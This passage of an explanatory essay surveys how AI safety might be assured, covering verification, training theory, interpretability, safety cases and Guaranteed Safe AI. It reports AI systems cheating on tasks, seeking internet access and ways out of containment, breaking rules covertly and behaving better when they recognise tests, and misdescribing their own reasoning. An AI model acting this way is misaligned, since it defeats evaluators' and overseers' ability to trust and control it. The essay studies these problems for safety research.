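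Lastly, Melo and colleagues propose that every AI system be guaranteed to stop, because an agent that loops forever may never produce an output for the judge to examine. They suggest either a step counter that forces a stop or a goal that increasingly penalizes continuing. The counter works whatever the system is trying to do, but the penalty works only if the system pursues the goal it was given, and whether an AI does that is the question they began with.

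Halting also matters less than the title of Melo and colleagues' paper suggests. An operating system is meant to run indefinitely, yet people can prove it safe by showing that a safety property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. A system that stops after one step can still do harm in that step, as GenProg's program did by deleting files. Melo and colleagues accept that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned or the check practical.

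### When the combined route works

The combined route needs a specification short enough for people to examine. The specification for matrix multiplication fits on a line, and Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes other experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They learned what they had left out partly by seeing what the search produced.

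If the design acts in the physical world, the proof also needs an accurate world model. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. It discovers a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Even if a proof based on that model were valid, the robot could still hit a forklift. Delgrange proposes that the verifier treat rarely visited routes as uncertified until the robot has gathered more data. That would help with gaps the robot can detect, but not with later changes to familiar routes, such as a forklift starting to use the main corridor.

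Finally, the check has to finish in a practical amount of time. When researchers ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of networks trained to be verifiable, it failed to settle about 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for one network. Developers can make checking easier by searching only among designs that suit the verifier, but the design they find may be less capable.

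A general-purpose language model currently meets none of these conditions, but some of its outputs do. For example, people can specify what a sorting routine written by a coding assistant should do and check a proof that it does so, even though nobody can specify everything the assistant itself should do.

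## What kind of assurance can deep learning support?

Developers can't prove a general-purpose language model safe without a complete specification, but they still have to decide whether to release it. Their evidence has to come from theories of training, examination of the finished network, tests, and safeguards around the model.

### What people choose and what training finds

People choose a neural network's *architecture*, the arrangement of its parameters and the calculations that link them. They also choose the training data and the *objective*, a formula that scores the network's outputs. *Gradient descent*, rather than a person, sets the values of the parameters by repeatedly making small changes that improve the score.

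Suppose a network has a single parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is wrong by 4, so the squared error is 16. By calculus, a tiny increase in *w* cuts the squared error by 16 times that increase, so the training program raises *w*. A step of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 takes *w* to 1.8 and the squared error down to 5.76. After a few more steps, *w* is close to 3.

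Developers usually first train a language model to predict the next word of a text. They then train it further to be a helpful assistant, for example on sample answers or on people's ratings of its answers. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for this further training work by changing the data the model learns from, which shapes its mechanism only indirectly. The paper compares AI development to running a chemical plant, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get a particular product. Unlike chemical engineers, however, AI developers don't know the properties of their product in advance.

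### How training differs from evolution

Gradient descent and evolution both keep changes that improve a score, but they find and use those changes differently.

| | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | A calculated slope for every parameter |
| What it needs from the score | A ranking of candidates | A score that changes smoothly, or an estimate of its slope |
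| What it keeps | A population | Usually one set of parameters |
| What it changes | In nature, genes that build a brain, which then learns | The parameters that do the computing |
| What it leaves unconstrained | Anything that doesn't affect the score | Anything that doesn't affect the score |

Each five-second trial in Thompson's circuit search produced one score and no information about which of the 1,800 bits to change. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, in one pass through the network. This is why people can train networks with billions of parameters, which random mutation would improve far too slowly.

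Training becomes more like evolution when the score has no slope to calculate. If the score is whether a program passes its tests, a small change to the program may take it from failing to passing, with no score in between. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes many programs, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Programs that pass by cheating also become more likely, unless someone notices and changes the score.

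Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution as a warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Natural selection favoured ancestors who looked for energy-rich food, but it produced people who like sweetness and later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that only correlated with helpfulness during training.

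Quintin Pope disputes the comparison with evolution in the 2022 essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. Natural selection acted on genes and couldn't correct what each person went on to learn, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Pope thinks a person's learning over a lifetime is a better comparison.

He is right that training gives developers much finer control than natural selection had, but they can use it only on behaviour they score. There is more direct evidence than either analogy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post written a year after the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that groups of OpenAI agents coordinated that summer to cheat on tasks and get internet access. The episode shows that training can produce behaviour its designers don't want, but not what goals, if any, the agents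 would pursue in other circumstances.

### Is deep learning alchemy?

In December 2017 the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi said at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had found ways to make dyes, glass and medicines, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi didn't mind alchemy in a photo-sharing app, but wanted systems used in health care to be built on rigorous knowledge.

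One of Rahimi's examples was *batch normalisation*, a widely used technique that rescales the signals passing between layers of a network and speeds up training. The usual explanation was that it kept each layer's inputs from shifting as earlier layers changed. Rahimi complained that people repeated this without having established it. In 2018, MIT researchers tested the explanation by deliberately adding shifts after the rescaling. The networks still trained well, so the explanation was probably wrong, even though the technique worked.

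Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, rejected Rahimi's charge. He argued that inventions often come before the theory that explains them. People used steam engines, for example, for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. He also argued that researchers had neglected neural networks for years partly because the theory was missing.

The argument returned in 2023, when the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert told VentureBeat that AI was alchemy. LeCun again called it engineering science, like the telescope, the steam engine or the aeroplane. Gilbert replied that such engineers had built on natural science and understood the underlying mechanisms. That is true of modern dams, his example, but not of early steam engines. His argument about size is stronger, because the theory behind a small dam also covers a large one, while researchers have no comparable theory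 of how a language model's behaviour changes as it grows.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had also compared training to alchemy. VentureBeat reports that he said of ChatGPT, "what we build is a process which builds the thing", and that people could study the mysterious result for years. Soares turned this distinction into a criticism in his 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, writing that modern AI engineering was about building enormous networks and training them on enormous amounts of data, "not about comprehending minds". He and Yudkowsky later described AI systems as "grown, not crafted", since in their view engineers understand the process that produces a model but not the model itself.

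### What practitioners know

People who train networks have knowledge that a newcomer with the same computers would lack. Suppose someone trains a model to write text, rewarding it when a second model answers "yes" to questions about that text. The second model is more likely to answer "yes" if the text contains the word "yes", so the first model may become a little more agreeable, then begin every sentence with "yes", and finally write nothing else. Practitioners recognise this kind of collapse and can limit it by stopping training early, penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, or averaging its parameters with the original ones.

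The Wright brothers' work on gliders shows how much can be learned by building and measuring, without waiting for a complete theory of flight. In 1901 they began to doubt the published figures on wings, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wing shapes. Their data were better, and the glider they based on them in 1902 could be controlled in pitch, roll and yaw.

But they could directly measure the lift and drag they cared about. AI developers can measure how well a model predicts text or solves problems, but they have no agreed way to measure whether it would behave well in circumstances they haven't tried. Practical knowledge can therefore be excellent for making a model more capable and still give little assurance about its behaviour.

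Networks also appear less fragile than this suggests, since researchers can often remove parts of a network or add noise to its signals with little loss of performance. That's a good reason to expect small accidental disturbances to do little harm, but it doesn't help if a model reliably does the wrong thing.

### Predicting the loss

The most successful theory-like results in deep learning are *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers use more parameters, data or computing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues trace them to work by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. For a language model, the error is usually the *loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss on a word is about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of one-half, and about 2.3 if the model gave it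 one-tenth.

A simple scaling law has the form

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is a floor that no model gets below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers train several small models to estimate *E*, *A* and α, then use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one. If α is 0.3, ten times as many parameters halve the distance to the floor. With a floor of 1.5, a loss of 2.5 would fall to 2.0 and then, after another tenfold increase, to 1.75.

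These predictions are useful to a company about to spend a lot of money on training. However, they are fitted to measurements, so they may fail outside the measured range. They also predict an average over all the text, which can hide large changes in rare cases. Suppose one word in a million comes after a cue that makes the model behave quite differently, and the loss on those words is 20 instead of 2. The overall loss would rise by only 0.000018, which is too little to detect with any scaling law, and a dangerous habit could change the loss just as little.

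To predict how a model will behave, developers have to measure its behaviour. Jones and colleagues did this when they used a small set of queries to estimate the chance of unwanted outputs across a much larger set, though their errors were often large. Reinforcement learning makes the loss on ordinary text even less informative about behaviour, because it changes what the model does after developers have trained it to predict text.

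### When the simpler solution wins

Two networks can have the same training loss and work differently. For example, there are 144 possible sums on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network trained on 100 of them could memorise the answers, or it could learn to add. Either way it would answer those 100 correctly, but a network that had memorised them would get the other 44 right only by chance. Researchers call this *underspecification*, because more than one solution fits the data.

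*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, gives some information about which solution is more likely. It usually deals with Bayesian learning, which assigns each parameter setting a probability based on how well it fits the data. A solution is then a region of settings that behave almost identically. A region can be probable because its settings fit the data very well or because it contains a great many of them.

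Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues set out an approximate formula for this trade-off. For *n* training examples, each region has a cost, and the region with the lower cost is more probable:

cost = *n* × loss + λ × ln *n*

Here λ measures the complexity of the solution. It is low when the parameters lie in a broad, flat basin, where large changes to them increase the loss only slightly. The formula leaves out smaller terms and becomes more accurate as *n* grows.

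Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 20. Their costs are:

| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579 | 638 |
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,184 |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,230 |

With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is overwhelmingly more probable, although it fits worse. The complex solution becomes more probable at about 9,100 examples, and by 10,000 its odds are about 2,700 to 1.

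If the simple solution is the wrong one, more data eventually corrects the mistake, but only because the two solutions have different losses. If both had a loss of 0.50, adding examples would only increase the simple one's lead. Likewise, more trials of the same kind would not have corrected the evolved networks that relied on food and poison always alternating.

The theory has two large gaps as a guide to real models. First, gradient descent does not necessarily find the most probable solution in the Bayesian sense, although in several experiments the theory has been a useful guide to what develops in small networks. Second, λ measures only how complex a solution is, so two solutions with the same loss and the same λ could still behave differently on new inputs.

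Other theoretical work predicts the order in which networks learn. Some simple networks first learn the patterns that explain most of the variation in the data. Small language models similarly learn which words often appear in pairs before they learn longer sequences or how to match nested brackets. No theory can yet reliably predict from a large model's training data what it will and won't do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that AI safety needs such a theory because tests cannot assure the safety of general systems in wide use. They accept that developing one may prove too hard.

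### Looking inside a trained network

Researchers in *interpretability* try to figure out how a trained network works. In one respect their job is easier than Thompson's was with the tone circuit, because they can read every number in the network, change any part and run it again, without interference from stray electrical effects. But there are billions of numbers, and none are labeled.

Researchers have completely explained how some small networks work. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned addition that wraps around, as on a clock, but with more numbers. It represented each number as an angle and added two numbers by rotating around a circle. During training, the network first memorised its examples. The rotation method then developed gradually, and only later did the network begin to answer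 new sums correctly. Someone measuring the rotation method's development could therefore have anticipated the sudden jump in scores.

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a language model, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some parts detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name, Mary. When the researchers disabled the copying parts, other parts took over some of the copying. Thompson had met a similar difficulty in his circuit, where freezing one cell at a time could miss cells that mattered together.

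Larger models are harder to explain. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then ones for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model identifies the state first and then its capital, because that explanation correctly predicted the effect of the replacement.

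The same study found that the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When someone asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. So a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong even when its answer is right. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out part of the model's calculation.

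A partial explanation can reveal a problem, as it did with the asthma patients in Caruana's pneumonia model, but it is much weaker evidence that no problem exists. Someone who understands most of how a network answers a question may have missed the part that responds to one rare phrase.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the parameters had to be zero. Each part then had few connections, so the researchers could isolate small groups of parts that did simple jobs, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These models are small and weak because they need much more computing than ordinary ones to reach the same ability.

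Explaining how a network works can sometimes help to prove how well it performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small networks trained to pick the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every possible list proves how often it is right. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 17 million runs, and each number added to the list multiplies the total by 64.

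Researchers can write a shorter proof by using the network's mechanism, which is to pay most attention to the largest number and copy whatever it attends to. If they can prove that larger numbers always attract enough extra attention, they can cover a huge group of lists at once. Gross and colleagues found that better explanations tended to give shorter proofs or tighter bounds. But the network's calculations also include small irregularities that fit no simple explanation. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of them, so the guaranteed accuracy falls well below the measured accuracy. A large model would have vastly more irregularities, and someone would still have to state the property to be proved, which is much harder for honesty than for picking the largest number.

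### Tests that a model can recognise

Most evidence about large models comes from tests, and the models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. In their 2025 study *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues examined whether models could distinguish test material from records of real use. The best models did so far more often than chance, though not as well as people.

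There is evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models not to break rules covertly. Covert rule-breaking fell sharply in later tests, but the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers removed these mentions from the reasoning, covert rule-breaking became more common. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the models recognising the tests.

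Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, except when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers would measure a rate of 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1%.

Researchers often detect whether a model recognizes a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This gives only a minimum count of the times a model recognizes one. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, argues that a model may not need to write out simple reasoning about whether it is being tested. METR (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly about test recognition, because it could weaken the company's assessment of the model's aims.

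Better tests can reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had a new model continue real conversations, which look much more like ordinary use than invented scenarios do. This is harder for dangerous actions, because developers can't let a model attack a real power station. Researchers can also suppress the internal activity that accompanies a model's recognition of a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse, but this works only if they have found all the activity that matters.

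### From a pilot report to 186 pages

AI companies have begun to combine these kinds of evidence in written *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear power stations and aircraft. A reader should be able to see which evidence supports each claim, and which claims would fail if a piece of evidence were wrong.

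Anthropic published something close to a safety case in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Claude models taking harmful actions of their own that helped cause a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model weakening safety research or hiding flaws in code. It also claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

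METR agreed that the risk was very low after seeing an unredacted version and interviewing staff. It accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. It disagreed mainly because it thought the model could in theory do a good deal of harmful reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down, and that the company's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

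That reason was bound to weaken as models improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) no longer relies on models being unreliable at complex tasks. Its first claim about misalignment is that models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The commentary adds that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. A safety case that relies on a safeguard also needs evidence that the safeguard is working.

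The report's third claim is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic gives four arguments for it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and how it tested them. It rates each argument's conclusion as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be false in the dangerous direction. The arguments overlap, so together they provide less assurance than four independent ones, which would cut the odds 625-fold if each cut them fivefold. For example, if earlier models passed their tests because they recognised the tests, the good record of those models and the good results of the new ones could both be misleading for the same reason. Knight and Leveson found the same kind of dependence between programs written by separate teams.

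In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as their best guess that the risk had been low as of July, again mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

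The review was light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. METR had much more access for a second review, about the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

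An argument that a model can't cause a catastrophe is a good reason to use that model, but it doesn't support using a more capable successor. The successor needs either new evidence that it can't cause a catastrophe or a different argument. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks the field isn't ready to provide such an argument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their raw evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

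### OpenAI's safety cases and a 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

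In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company uses during research, use by staff and release to the public. The company now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

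Claims about containment are easier to check than claims about a model's aims. Engineers can time the halt, inspect the network connections and, for small enough parts of the system, prove that one program can't reach another, all without understanding the model. But a model without internet access is of limited use, and the protection weakens once customers give it access to their email, code and money. The halt also helps only after a person or a monitoring program has noticed a problem, and an agent can take many actions in 35 seconds.

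## Could an advanced AI be designed from theory, and would it be safer?

Tests, partial explanations and containment are ways of coping with an AI system that nobody designed from theory. In 2015 Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that researchers should work out the principles of advanced AI before anyone builds it. Under later proposals, developers would train the AI and use theory only to derive a model, a rule or a checker to go around it.

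### Soares's case for theory first

In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares starts with Bird and Layzell's evolved radio, which they could not have foreseen from a simulation. He expects a smarter search to produce more surprises of this kind. He concludes that testing is essential but not enough, and that developers must also understand how the search works and why it should produce only acceptable solutions.

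Evolved circuits and GenProg's patches support his claim about the surprises. His remedy is harder to defend because, as one commenter on the essay pointed out, researchers already understood how to train networks fairly well, but didn't understand the resulting networks. A useful theory would have to explain both the training methods and the networks they produce.

To find such a theory, Soares proposed looking for problems that nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power. He took the idea from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by working through every possible continuation. No computer could run it, and almost half a century passed before Deep Blue beat the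 world champion by taking shortcuts. But looking for those shortcuts first required the idea of searching a tree of moves. Soares thought AI safety was still at Poe's stage, without a solution that would work even with unlimited computing power.

### A Jupiter-sized computer and a simple goal

Soares's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, whose only job is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and it doesn't matter what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. Soares says no one would know how to program it.

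Some other tasks are easy with that much computing power. One is getting high scores from an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks a question about it and scores the answer. A program based on a limited version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, could test every possible computer program, up to some length, as a theory of how the box works, then choose the answer with the highest expected score. It could do this without interpreting any of the theories. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan would probably be to break it open and set the score to the maximum.

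A program with a goal about diamond receives no outside score for how much diamond there is. Two theories might predict exactly the same camera images, though in one the vault is full of diamonds and in the other someone has hung a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. To prefer the first, the program has to find the carbon atoms in each theory, and nothing labels them. Even if the programmers label them, the program may later adopt a better theory that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. A goal about carbon atoms would then refer to nothing in the new theory, unless the program could work out which groups of particles correspond to carbon atoms.

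A person could instead press a reward button whenever the machine seemed to be making diamond. That gives the machine a score again, but also a reason to get the button pressed without making diamond.

Another commenter thought that part of the puzzle came from assuming unlimited computing power. A machine with limited resources would use a rough model for most purposes and a detailed one when the extra precision was worth the effort, never settling on one true theory. It would therefore have to learn how carbon atoms relate to smaller particles just to function. Language models give this objection some support, since they can discuss diamond as a gemstone, a crystal or an arrangement of particles. But such a model, if trained to make diamond, might still pursue whatever had earned it reward rather than diamond itself.

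### Test early and scale up

Jacob Cannell replied to Soares in the same thread. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, which has no single right answer but an endless range of approximations with different trade-offs. Graphics programmers compare a new way of drawing shadows with an old one by running both and looking at the results, rather than trying to prove that the new one is better. Cannell thought that advanced AI would be similar, and that the best designs would usually be too complicated to analyse formally.

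Cannell therefore wanted to test safety long before any AI was superintelligent. Developers might start with a population of about 100 childlike AIs, keep the designs that behaved best, and repeat the process as the AIs became more numerous and more intelligent. They would learn from experiments how good behaviour changed with scale. This would not guarantee safety, but he pointed out that nobody can guarantee the safety of future human populations either.

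His plan is a search that selects AIs for good behaviour. It should work well against faults that show up early, but it would also keep any AI that behaved well only while it was weak or under observation, as Ofria's self-copying programs did. A commenter raised this possibility at the time.

Soares answered that people had given up on theory too early in the past. In the 1970s, programmers built "expert systems" from long lists of hand-written rules. They could have said that the world is too uncertain for a tidier approach. Then Judea Pearl and others developed *probabilistic graphical models*, which represent causes and effects as a network and calculate how evidence about one thing changes the probability of the rest.

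A burglar alarm shows what the rules lacked. Suppose that each night there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a burglary and an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of an earthquake, and that either one sets off the alarm. If the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises to about one-half. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the chance falls back to 1 in 1,000, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. The rule "if the alarm rings, suspect a burglar" provides no way to withdraw the suspicion, so a programmer would have to add an exception for earthquakes, then another for power cuts. The graphical model handles them all with one calculation. Soares believed that AI still lacked several tools as important as this one.

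Cannell was not persuaded. He said graphical models had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while robots, speech recognition systems and fighter jets kept using hand-written rules for decades. Neural networks eventually replaced most of those rules.

Soares also asked how a programmer from the future would explain the way an advanced AI builds its picture of the world. Cannell expected the programmer to say that it used various neural networks and that the programmers had "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". He was right about the networks, but researchers can still explain large models only in part.

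### What became of MIRI's research

MIRI called this kind of work *highly reliable agent design*. It covered questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how strongly it should believe a mathematical statement it has no time to prove, and when it can trust a more powerful successor that it can't simulate. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

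Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed this research in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he could find no case of anyone using a complete theory of this sort to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also counted against it the lack of interest among AI researchers, including outside reviewers of five of MIRI's papers. He estimated about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would help significantly if little other safety research took place, and about 10% once he allowed for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

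Dewey warned that parts of his assessment were probably wrong. A lack of advocates is also weak evidence about an unfashionable subject, and Dewey himself thought philosophers had undervalued MIRI's work on decision theory. His point about applications was stronger, because a correct theory may not help somebody train a network, just as Shannon's perfect chess program doesn't help a player choose a move within three minutes.

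According to MIRI's strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the theoretical work was its main focus from 2013, but in 2017 it moved most of its effort to a new, engineering-heavy line of research. Soares wrote in 2020 that this newer research had "largely failed", a verdict sometimes taken to cover the earlier theory as well. The theory team stayed the same size until mid-2024, when, according to MIRI, its members left to continue as independent researchers.

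By then MIRI had turned to policy. In December 2024 it concluded that technical research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). According to its *Research* page, MIRI now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. One employee, giving a personal view during MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), still thought the theory team had been a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agents.

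None of this refutes Soares's premises, and MIRI still believes that nobody understands advanced AI well enough to build it safely. But the history does weaken the hope that a small group could supply that understanding before other people built powerful systems without it. MIRI planned to derive nearly everything important from theory and to use only learning methods whose behaviour the designers understood. The plan never produced a system whose abilities anyone could compare with those of a trained model.

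### A trained system behind a checked gate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking what an AI does without explaining how it works. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that an output or a whole system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The AI can't act on the world until the verifier has approved.

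Soares wanted to understand the search well enough to trust what it found. Dalrymple and colleagues want a check strong enough to make that understanding unnecessary, so the AI could be produced in any way, including as an ordinary trained network that nobody can interpret.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. A world model might be a trained black-box simulator, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a model that follows provably from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from those that give no quantitative result, through those that run standard tests or automated attacks, to those that produce a proof short enough for a person to read. The researchers count a guarantee as strong only if the verifier at least establishes how much of the space of possibilities it has left unchecked.

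Proponents of principled design cite bridges as evidence that theory makes engineering safer. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood structures better. Steel and inspections also improved over the same period, so the decline wasn't due to theory alone.

### Keeping a power grid near 50 hertz

A much simplified power grid shows how the three parts fit together. The grid should run at 50 hertz. Its frequency falls when customers use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. A trained network controls a large battery that can correct the frequency by charging or discharging.

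Let *x* be the gap between the actual frequency and 50 hertz. In the world model, the gap one second later is

*x* + *u* + *d*

where *u* is the battery's correction, at most 0.1 hertz in either direction, and *d* is the effect of everything the controller can't predict. The model doesn't try to forecast *d*. It allows any value from −0.05 to 0.05. The specification is that the gap must never exceed 0.5 hertz in either direction.

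Every second, the network proposes a correction. The verifier accepts it only if *x* + *u* lies between −0.45 and 0.45, so that no permitted value of *d* can take the gap past 0.5. If the verifier rejects the proposal, a simple backup controller takes over for that second and pushes the frequency 0.1 hertz back towards 50. The verifier can reject a proposal only when the gap is already more than 0.35, so the push reduces the gap to between 0.25 and 0.4, which leaves enough room for *d*. If the grid starts within the limit, every step keeps it there.

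The proof is complete and does not depend on the network. It would hold even if the network proposed the worst possible correction every second. A well-trained network would still be useful, because it could save money or reduce battery wear while staying within the limits.

The guarantee holds only if the model's assumptions do. If a large power station fails and *d* is −0.2, a gap of −0.45 becomes −0.65. Engineers could allow for that in the model, but they would need a battery twice as powerful, because the backup can keep the gap within its limit only if the battery's largest correction is at least as big as the largest disturbance. The model also leaves out how much charge the battery holds, so an hour-long shortage could drain it even though the proof would still be valid. The model also assumes that the frequency meter is accurate.

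The specification also has a gap, because a controller given the added power to disconnect customers could keep the frequency perfect by cutting off a hospital.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at one in a billion per second, the grid's guarantee would hold for a year with a probability of about 97%. But someone has to justify that value of ε, and doing so from records alone, by the 3/*n* rule, would take about 95 years of readings with no disturbance outside the permitted range. A proof about a physical system therefore still depends on statistics, or on expert judgement about what could go wrong.

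### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in a widely discussed critique that nobody will get strong guarantees about AI in the physical world any time soon. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied to him and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

One of Dickson's examples was the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified software that helped it land on Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a faulty transistor in the computer that ran the software. He thought that proofs about physical systems would at best describe rough approximations over short periods. He added that a precise forecast needs precise data about the starting conditions, which nobody has for a human body, let alone a society.

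Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. She calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The grid model is one, as long as *d* stays between −0.05 and 0.05. Short periods needn't be a problem either, because the verifier only has to show, each time, that the backup could still recover.

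This answers Dickson's point about exact data. It is still hard to find limits wide enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. A model that allows every possible disturbance is sound, but no controller could pass its check.

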